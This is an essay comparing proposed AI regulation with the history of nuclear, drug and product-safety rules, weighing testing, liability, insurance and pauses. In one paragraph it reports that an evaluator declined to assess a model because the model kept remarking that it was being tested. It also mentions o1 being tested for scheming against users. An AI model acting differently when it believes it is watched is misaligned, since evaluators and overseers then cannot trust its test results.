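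Crawford's model for testing is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which American fire insurers sponsored in the 1890s after faulty wiring began burning down buildings they had thought safe. He compares it with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve* describes how UL worked. Its engineers bent and stretched wire, soaked it to see whether current leaked, and set a cheap toaster on a pine board, where flames enveloped it within six minutes. They also inspected factories and bought products in ordinary shops to check that manufacturers weren't sending in special samples. Manufacturers paid for the tests because buyers would pay more for goods with the UL label.

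METR does technical work similar to UL's, but UL was effective because its backers were insurers, who lost money whenever a bad product got through. METR has no equivalent backing. Few buyers of AI services would pay extra for assurance that a model can't help someone make a weapon, since the victims would mostly be other people. An outside tester also can't buy an unreleased model, so it depends on the developer for access.

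Collier agreed with Crawford about nuclear power. She called its overregulation in the United States "a terrible policy mistake," and she could easily imagine people causing a similar one by warning about AI, because it's hard to control how strongly the public reacts to a real risk. But she found people's fear in the 1970s understandable, since they had lived with nuclear weapons and fallout from bomb tests. She also thought a competent regulator can be good for an industry, and gave aviation as her example.

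Aviation is a stronger counterexample than she made it. The Federal Aviation Administration must review and approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and flying became both very safe and very common under that system. Crawford can reply that the same agency has banned supersonic flight over land since 1973. He could also say that the people who certify aircraft draw on decades of crash investigations, and nobody has that kind of record for advanced AI. But that lack of experience also counts against him, because it makes it harder for developers to know when a model is ready.

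### Can a government require tests without giving approval?

Crawford wants AI models to be tested before release, but does not want an agency that approves releases. Whether these two positions are compatible depends on what happens when a model fails its test, and American product law has several ways of handling products that fail.

| System | Before sale | Who can block a sale in advance |
|---|---|---|
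| FDA under the 1906 law | Nothing | Nobody |
| FDA under the 1938 law | Company shows safety | FDA, if it objects within 60 days |
| FDA under the 1962 law | Company shows safety and effectiveness | FDA, with no automatic approval |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | A laboratory tests some products | Nobody for most products; the agency bans a few |
| Underwriters Laboratories | Manufacturer may pay for tests | Nobody, though buyers may insist on the label |

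The Consumer Product Safety Commission comes closest to what Crawford wants. It requires tests for some products but reviews none before sale. Manufacturers can choose among competing laboratories, which need the commission's accreditation to test children's products. If a product proves dangerous, the commission manages a recall. An AI law could similarly require a company to have its model tested and publish the results, but let the company decide whether to release it. A bad result would be evidence in court if the model later hurt someone.

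This arrangement relies on being able to act after release, which is impossible for some AI models. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, they can't be collected the way FDA field agents collected the poisoned medicine. For those models, a required test protects the public only if failing it prevents release, which makes the test a form of approval.

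A testing requirement could also gradually become an approval requirement. The 1938 drug law had a firm deadline, but Congress removed it 24 years later after a scandal. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Executive Order 14409 established the first federal review framework for the most advanced AI models in June 2026, and that the framework is voluntary. The AEC's guides for reactor builders were also voluntary, but became binding in practice. By Crawford's own theory, a serious AI accident would make the new framework stricter and probably compulsory.

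Testing before release also has limits. A May 2026 Fortune article argues that regulators cannot foresee every task people will give a model or every tool it will use, including tools that don't exist when it is certified, and recommends continuous evaluation in real use. That supports Crawford's case for monitoring and his objection to "proven safe," but it means passing a test should reassure people less than a UL label does.

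### Making companies pay afterward

Crawford's main alternative to approval is liability, which Devanney also wanted for nuclear power. In his example, new laws in the early twentieth century made it easier for injured American factory workers and their families to collect compensation from employers. Employers then had a financial reason to put guards on machines and study the causes of accidents, and injury rates eventually fell by around 90 percent, according to his essay in The Roots of Progress. He doesn't claim that liability solves everything, and he points readers to an AI proposal by the economist Robin Hanson and to Tyler Cowen's objections to it.

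The factory example shows that liability can work, though the change in the law is unlikely to account for all of the 90 percent fall, since machinery and management were changing too. Unlike AI catastrophes, factory accidents were frequent and mostly small, so employers could pay for them and insurers could work out which factories were dangerous. A company that caused a pandemic could not pay for the damage, and if a catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no lawsuit. Once the damage exceeds everything a company owns, further damage costs it nothing more, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

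In 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts charge companies for a catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases where an AI system came close to causing something much worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $1 billion. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a lesser accident that reveals the same danger. If the court would add $10 billion to the damages for the lesser accident, the company faces an expected $1 billion in punitive damages before release, equal to the risk it is imposing on everyone else. American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but Weil would allow these damages without either. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance so that they could pay.

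The proposal answers the objection in principle, but it works only if a smaller accident comes before the catastrophe. If the catastrophe comes without one, the company never pays for the danger. A court would also have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that did not happen, and in the example an error of a factor of ten would change what the company owes by tens of billions of dollars. Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent for the insurance part of the proposal, because Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957 when private insurers would not cover the worst case.

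Compulsory insurance would also bring back a private form of approval, since a developer could not operate without finding an insurer. Crawford might accept that, because insurers compete and lose business if they refuse too much. A July 2026 article in AI Frontiers argues for compulsory insurance on other grounds. Developers now choose their own safety auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them, whereas an insurer has its own capital at stake. This would supply the financial pressure that made UL work. Another article there suggests that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it already does with hypothetical terrorist attacks.

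### His views in 2025 and 2026

Crawford's later writing is friendlier to safety work and less sweeping in its criticism of regulators. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he published online in installments ending in late 2025, he presents safety testing as part of progress, even where it slows new products down. In the chapter on solutionism, he praises the FDA scientists who spent two decades after 1938 working out how to test drugs for toxicity, and the biologists who called a moratorium on some genetic experiments in the 1970s until they could agree on precautions. He evidently doesn't object to every pause, though this one was voluntary, narrow and temporary.

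The same chapter notes that outside experts had tested OpenAI's o1 model, and that the model's tests covered cyberattacks, help with weapons, and scheming against its users. Crawford concedes that AI companies may be doing too much about minor risks and too little about major ones. But he leaves the final decision to the people who build the technology, telling them that "it is up to you to judge when it is ready."

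In *A playbook for the next century of progress*, Crawford repeats the argument about incentives for regulation in general, but also describes the kind of agency he would accept. Devanney would let the NRC disappear, while Crawford wants an NRC that weighs costs against benefits and sees developing energy as its job. He likes a proposal to grant permits by default within about 90 days and then audit whether projects obey the law. He also prefers rules that set an outcome to rules that prescribe a procedure. His best example is the catalytic converter. Clean air laws required cuts in exhaust emissions that engine adjustments alone could not achieve, so manufacturers had to invent new technology, and by the early 1980s emissions of carbon monoxide and unburned fuel were 96 percent below 1960s levels. He does not apply these ideas to AI in his discussion of regulation there, and outcome rules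 would be hard to apply to it, because inspectors can measure a car's exhaust but have no comparable way to measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe.

By early 2026, Crawford was much more impressed by AI. In March, after six weeks of building software with AI agents, he wrote that it was "impossible not to see that this is going to change the world." He does not appear to have replaced his 2024 list of rules, and he remained wary of paperwork. In February, under the heading "AI regulation that kills creativity," he reprinted the policy writer Dean Ball's attack on a New York bill that would make real estate brokers who use AI file yearly impact assessments.

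The same February digest has evidence bearing on his two main remedies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, had declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. UL never had to allow for products that might behave differently under test, since a toaster works the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen. Crawford also reprinted a warning from Chris Painter of METR, the organization Crawford had compared to UL. Painter wrote that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in," because models were outgrowing the available tests faster than researchers could replace them.

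Crawford then commented on an Anthropic paper which suggested that failures of powerful AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the single-minded pursuit of a wrong goal. He agreed that people had underrated industrial accidents, but said the pursuit of a wrong goal was no less worrying, since more coherent systems would also be better at it. Liability is well suited to accidents of the kind that happened in factories, but it is much weaker against a system that causes no small accidents before a very large one.

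## Dourado, other progress writers and the dispute over the nuclear comparison

Crawford worries that governments will regulate AI the way they regulated reactors. In early 2023 Eli Dourado, another prominent writer in the movement, was more worried about rules unrelated to AI. Dourado, an economist, was then at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University and had earlier worked at Boom, a company developing supersonic airliners.

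### Why societies prevent more than they build

In *Eli Dourado AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Progress Forum, Dourado (2023) guessed that large reactors could supply power at 2 cents per kWh "if the industry and regulations were not so dysfunctional." He faulted the industry for making every large plant a one-off. Small reactors might solve that problem because factories could build identical copies, but he thought their power would cost at least 4 cents per kWh. He gave no calculation for the 2-cent figure, which is ambitious even compared with the roughly 3 cents that Devanney thinks possible.

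Dourado also offered a theory of why societies build so little. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Laws and norms can get people to cooperate. But people feel losses more keenly than gains, so they agree on rules to "prevent something bad from happening" more readily than on ways to "make something great happen." On this theory, the fault lies with the public rather than with officials' incentives, which Crawford blames. If Dourado is right, abolishing an agency would achieve little, because voters would soon want another one. He didn't expect the public to change, and hoped that elites would quietly remove small obstacles. He was trying to get geothermal drilling the same exemption from environmental review that oil and gas drilling already had.

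The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the law at issue in the Calvert Cliffs ruling, requires that review. It covers major federal actions, which include issuing permits, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Why are we so slow today?* Zvi Mowshowitz's *NEPA, Permitting and Energy Roundup #2* quotes Dourado calling NEPA "the most harmful law in the United States" and blaming it for endless litigation.

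On the forum, Dourado explained how lawsuits could keep raising the requirements. An environmental group sues, and a judge finds the agency's study inadequate. The agency could appeal, but the Supreme Court may not take the case, and the agency has to comply with the ruling in the meantime. Once it has fixed the study, it has little reason to keep fighting. Dourado said the Supreme Court has ruled against this kind of obstruction every time, but few cases get that far, so the lower courts' demands stand. A precedent would help everyone who builds later, but nobody wants to pay for it alone. A reader objected that companies can join these cases, as Monsanto once did, and Dourado conceded the point.

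Much of the resulting work has little to do with protecting the environment. Dourado (2023) writes in *Bringing NEPA Back to Basics* that most of the paperwork concerns projects that agencies already know will do no significant harm. New York's transit authority, which wanted to charge drivers for entering the busiest part of Manhattan, waited two years for federal officials to decide which of two kinds of study it had to write. In March 2021 they chose the less demanding one.

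This ratchet has since loosened. As Lazarus (2025) recounts in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta*, Congress amended the law for the first time in more than fifty years, and that seems to have helped persuade the Supreme Court to weaken the law's requirements in the *Seven County* case. The theory that nobody ever loosens such rules has to account for this change, even though it took decades. The amendment was also bipartisan, which is roughly what Dourado hoped for.

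### Old rules and new machines

Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, an essay from January 2023, asked whether AI might transform daily life and leave the economy much as it was. Computers and smartphones had done that, in his view, because they did not remove the main obstacles in the biggest industries. He went through four of them:

- **Housing:** Local land-use rules drive costs in big cities. The internet had not even dislodged real estate agents, who still took nearly 6 percent of most sales.
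- **Energy:** Anyone building a solar farm, a reactor or a power line faces years of permits, opposition and lawsuits.
- **Transport:** Besides the ban on supersonic flight over land, Dourado cited the Biden administration's opposition to cutting even one crew member from freight trains.
- **Health:** The cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. Dourado attributed most of this to dysfunction in the industry, so government rules are only part of his case.

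Dourado was sure AI would disrupt the media, which don't have to file environmental impact statements. But media make up only about 2 percent of the world economy. Even if AI made every film and article free to produce, the world could make everything it makes today with about 2 percent fewer resources. Dourado also noted on the forum that industries that improve quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy while stagnant ones grow, so the stagnant ones matter increasingly.

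One questioner there offered him a choice between ideal policy and a set of scientific breakthroughs that included working nanotechnology and "benevolent AI." Dourado chose the breakthroughs. He said nanotechnology would be "born free" because no agency existed to regulate it, and he expected the same of AI. He found the choice close because he thought better policy might be worth ten or more years of research. The questioner had assumed the AI would be benevolent, so Dourado's answer doesn't address how to make it so. In the essay and the forum answers, he neither mentions ALARA nor says what safety rules AI should face.

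Dourado's forecasts about AI have aged badly. He wrote that language models could not curate their own output, that there was "no real cognition" inside ChatGPT, and that matching the human brain would take a couple of decades. In July 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentioned that an AI model had just helped settle an 87-year-old open problem in mathematics (CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026)). Dourado had half expected to be wrong. He recalled trying online video as a teenager, getting about one frame a second, and deciding that it would never work.

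The economic argument holds up better, because a model's ability to prove theorems does not by itself get a power line approved. The energy bottleneck has also begun to affect AI development. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) lists the shortage of nuclear power among the constraints. One of Dourado's readers on the forum drew the more worrying conclusion that if rules keep AI out of most industries, developers may automate their own research first, and AI could become far more powerful before most people see any effect on their jobs.

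### Whether governments would restrain the right things

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, drew a different lesson from nuclear history. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, observed that governments cracked down on civilian nuclear power while racing each other to build nuclear weapons. He expected them to likewise slow AI companies down while their own militaries pressed ahead. He argued that politicians have little reason to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election. He said they already neglect public debt and climate change for the same reason.

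This seems to contradict Dourado, who thinks societies are too keen to prevent bad things. Both views can be right if voters demand protection from visible, nearby harms and ignore distant ones. A regulator answering to such voters would be strict about the wrong risks. Tabarrok's example is a Senate hearing in May 2023, where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

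Tabarrok's best evidence is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). He treated the success of the 1970s environmental movement as the most that AI safety campaigners could hope for, since it won laws that bound the government itself. Those laws now obstruct wind and solar farms, while oil and gas have exemptions. But the example also shows that a determined movement can make politicians act against their short-term interests, which weakens his claim that they will ignore AI risk.

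One reader asked why companies, which care about the next quarter's profit, would do any better. Tabarrok answered that the value of an asset reflects its future. A farmer about to retire doesn't exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. The farmer has this incentive because he would bear the loss himself, whereas an AI company would mostly not bear the losses it caused. Tabarrok agreed that companies' incentives are badly misaligned, and said the real question was whether governments could improve them.

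Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly out of disillusionment with the direction of AI policy, gave the sharpest reply. He accepted most of Tabarrok's criticism of governments and had himself called regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, the most likely outcome. He still wanted to try regulation because he thought the world's chances were worse without it. He compared it to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery.

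At minimum, Kokotajlo proposed requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) in secret. Companies would also publish the goals and limits their systems are supposed to have, and their reasons for believing the systems have them. At the other extreme, he proposed moving all AGI research into one United Nations project, where member countries would vote on each major training run. Most of Crawford's criticism doesn't apply to disclosure, because companies wouldn't need official approval. The UN project would require review and approval, and it would have no competitors.

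Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, calculated how much a pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction to benefit people now alive. About 0.7 percent of people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year delay has to cut the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo thought a year's pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett put the whole risk at not much above 10 percent, which leaves little room for an improvement that size, but he found it plausible that a pause could reduce the risk by more than 0.7 points. That threshold is higher than it should be, because it assumes that AI would end all deaths at once.

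The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a risk that Barnett's calculation omits. He thought the strictest rules had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, either by leading to totalitarian government or by handing AI safety work to people who are worse at it.

### Does alarm produce bad rules?

The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, objects to heavy regulation of both nuclear power and AI. In *The New Atomic Age*, Smith (2025) told a House subcommittee that LNT and ALARA together create "an unending treadmill." Smith cites Works in Progress for this mechanism, which is Devanney's. His example was Connecticut Yankee, a reactor that took about five years and $1 billion in today's money to build, and he said that such plants were the norm "for decades." That overstates the record, since American costs stopped falling around 1970. He added that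 nuclear rules were only part of the problem. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, including seven years of paperwork.

The testimony doesn't discuss rules for AI, but the institute had addressed them a year earlier in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. In that paper, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argued that talk of human extinction pushes lawmakers toward rules that could "chill or cancel beneficial innovation," though they accept that AI can pose real threats. Their first example of extreme rhetoric is a *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an end to all large training runs and for airstrikes on rogue data centers if necessary.

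Public fear did help shape nuclear policy, so the concern is reasonable. But the tone of a warning is poor evidence about whether it is true. The Senate hearing also suggests that frightening people doesn't reliably produce the rules the speaker wants, since the senators responded to a warning about extinction by asking about jobs and music royalties.

### When a mistake could be final

In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2023) made the nuclear comparison more forcefully than Crawford had. He wrote that antinuclear activists "weren't saving the human future; they were destroying it," because they treated any reactor cheap enough to compete as insufficiently safe and so kept the world burning fossil fuels.

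The blogger Scott Alexander agreed with him about nuclear power but not about AI. Most technologies are good bets, he argued, because when one goes wrong, the damage is limited and society can bet again. But a gambler should never stake everything, however good the odds. Suppose a bet doubles your stake three times out of four and otherwise loses it. If you bet all your money ten times in a row, you have about a 6 percent chance of having anything left. If you bet half of it each time, you always have something left, and your money grows by about 14 percent a round in the long run. Developing a technology that could end civilization is like betting everything, because society could not recover from losing as it can from a reactor accident.

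A defender of AI can reply that its development involves many separate bets. Most systems could not end civilization even if they failed badly, and developers can learn from each one before building the next. That would justify special caution with the most powerful systems and ordinary rules for the rest. Giving up AI carries risks too. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes Alexander's own estimates of about a 20 percent chance that AI destroys the world, and a better than even chance that a world without it ends up dead or in steep decline within a century. He supports short, carefully designed pauses.

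His objection also doesn't undermine Crawford's account of agencies, because officials might be just as slow and afraid of blame whatever the stakes. But it does change how much delay is worth accepting. Waiting ten years for a safer reactor means ten more years of coal smoke, which isn't worth it if the old reactor was already safe. A ten-year delay in AI could be worth accepting if it substantially lowered the chance of extinction.

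### Living without a technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and likely effects of AI, used nuclear power to answer people like Alexander who fear a future without AI. Someone told in 1978 that the United States would finish no newly started reactor until 2023 might have guessed that nuclear war or economic collapse was the cause. AI Impacts points out that one industry stalled while the rest of society carried on. The group expects that a regulatory ratchet could stop AI in the same unremarkable way, without the global police state that some critics of a long pause predict. Someone who wants to stop AI could therefore push for the kind of regulation Crawford warns against.

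AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimated what the United States would gain from better nuclear rules. It began with an American nuclear price of $150 per megawatt-hour, about 80 percent of which is construction. At South Korean construction costs, a quarter of the American level, the price would fall to $60. The paper therefore assumed that, under better rules, nuclear power could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. If nuclear plants replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, the country would save $16 billion a year and avoid about 20,000 deaths from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money directly and avoid about 2,000 deaths. The estimate attributes the whole gap between American and Korean construction costs to regulation, which is more than the cost studies support.

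Coal and gas also did the same job as reactors, so Americans never went without electricity. If AI can do things that nothing else can, such as finding cures that human researchers would miss, a halt would leave people without those benefits. Nuclear power also never stopped everywhere. France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors, and China is building more of them. A long halt to AI would have to cover every country able to develop it.

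AI Impacts concedes that AI is easier to copy and to work on remotely than most technologies. But it argues that governments have something to control because only a few companies make the most advanced hardware, and that innovation rarely moves to countries that flout international rules. It limits its historical claim to pauses of around fifty years.

### Accidents and backlash

In 2025 CNAS drew almost the opposite lesson from Crawford's. It argued that accidents turned the public against nuclear power, so keeping AI from stalling means preventing its first disaster. The full article, published by Just Security, cites statistical work associating Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build reactors than before. To avoid a similar reaction to AI, CNAS wanted expert government testing,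 a central system for reporting incidents, and response plans agreed with companies in advance.

The American record fits this story only in part. Apart from Vogtle 3 and 4, every reactor the United States had completed by 2023 was started by 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. Costs were already rising by then, so the accident cannot have started the decline. According to AI Impacts, antinuclear groups never defeated the industry in national politics, even after the accident, and tighter NRC rules were what hurt it. CNAS could answer that Three Mile Island led to many of those rules.

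Other countries provide better evidence for a backlash. After Chernobyl, 70 to 80 percent of Italian voters took the antinuclear side in a referendum, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, just after Fukushima. Germany decided to phase out its reactors the same year. France kept its reactors, so a backlash after a serious accident is likely but not inevitable.

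Crawford and CNAS both want testing, and neither wants heavy rules, but they differ on whether government oversight will stay light. CNAS's requests have grown. In a November report, CNAS (2025) predicted that voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the government would probably be insufficient. By July 2026, CNAS wanted mandatory incident reports and an extension of the federal framework for reviewing advanced models to systems that companies use only internally. These may be sensible responses to more powerful AI, but Crawford could also call them early signs that oversight is ratcheting up.

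### How much history the comparison leaves out

Some effective altruists who like nuclear power dislike its use as a one-line warning about AI. Taken literally, the comparison implies that governments would change the rules so often that companies would abandon training runs halfway. AI would then stay too expensive to compete with human workers, and engineers would leave until nobody knew how to build models cheaply. Lifting the rules would not bring them back, just as repealing nuclear regulations doesn't restore experienced construction crews and suppliers. AI companies are less exposed to this last problem because they train new models far more often than utilities build reactors. Medicine may offer a closer parallel. AI Impacts notes that regulation has almost eliminated human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

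The best reply is that regulation can have done great harm in the past even if many other things now keep reactors expensive. People who have studied the industry generally accept that backfitting was very costly. That supports a narrower warning about AI than the one-line version, such as that developers should be told what tests a model must pass before they start training it.
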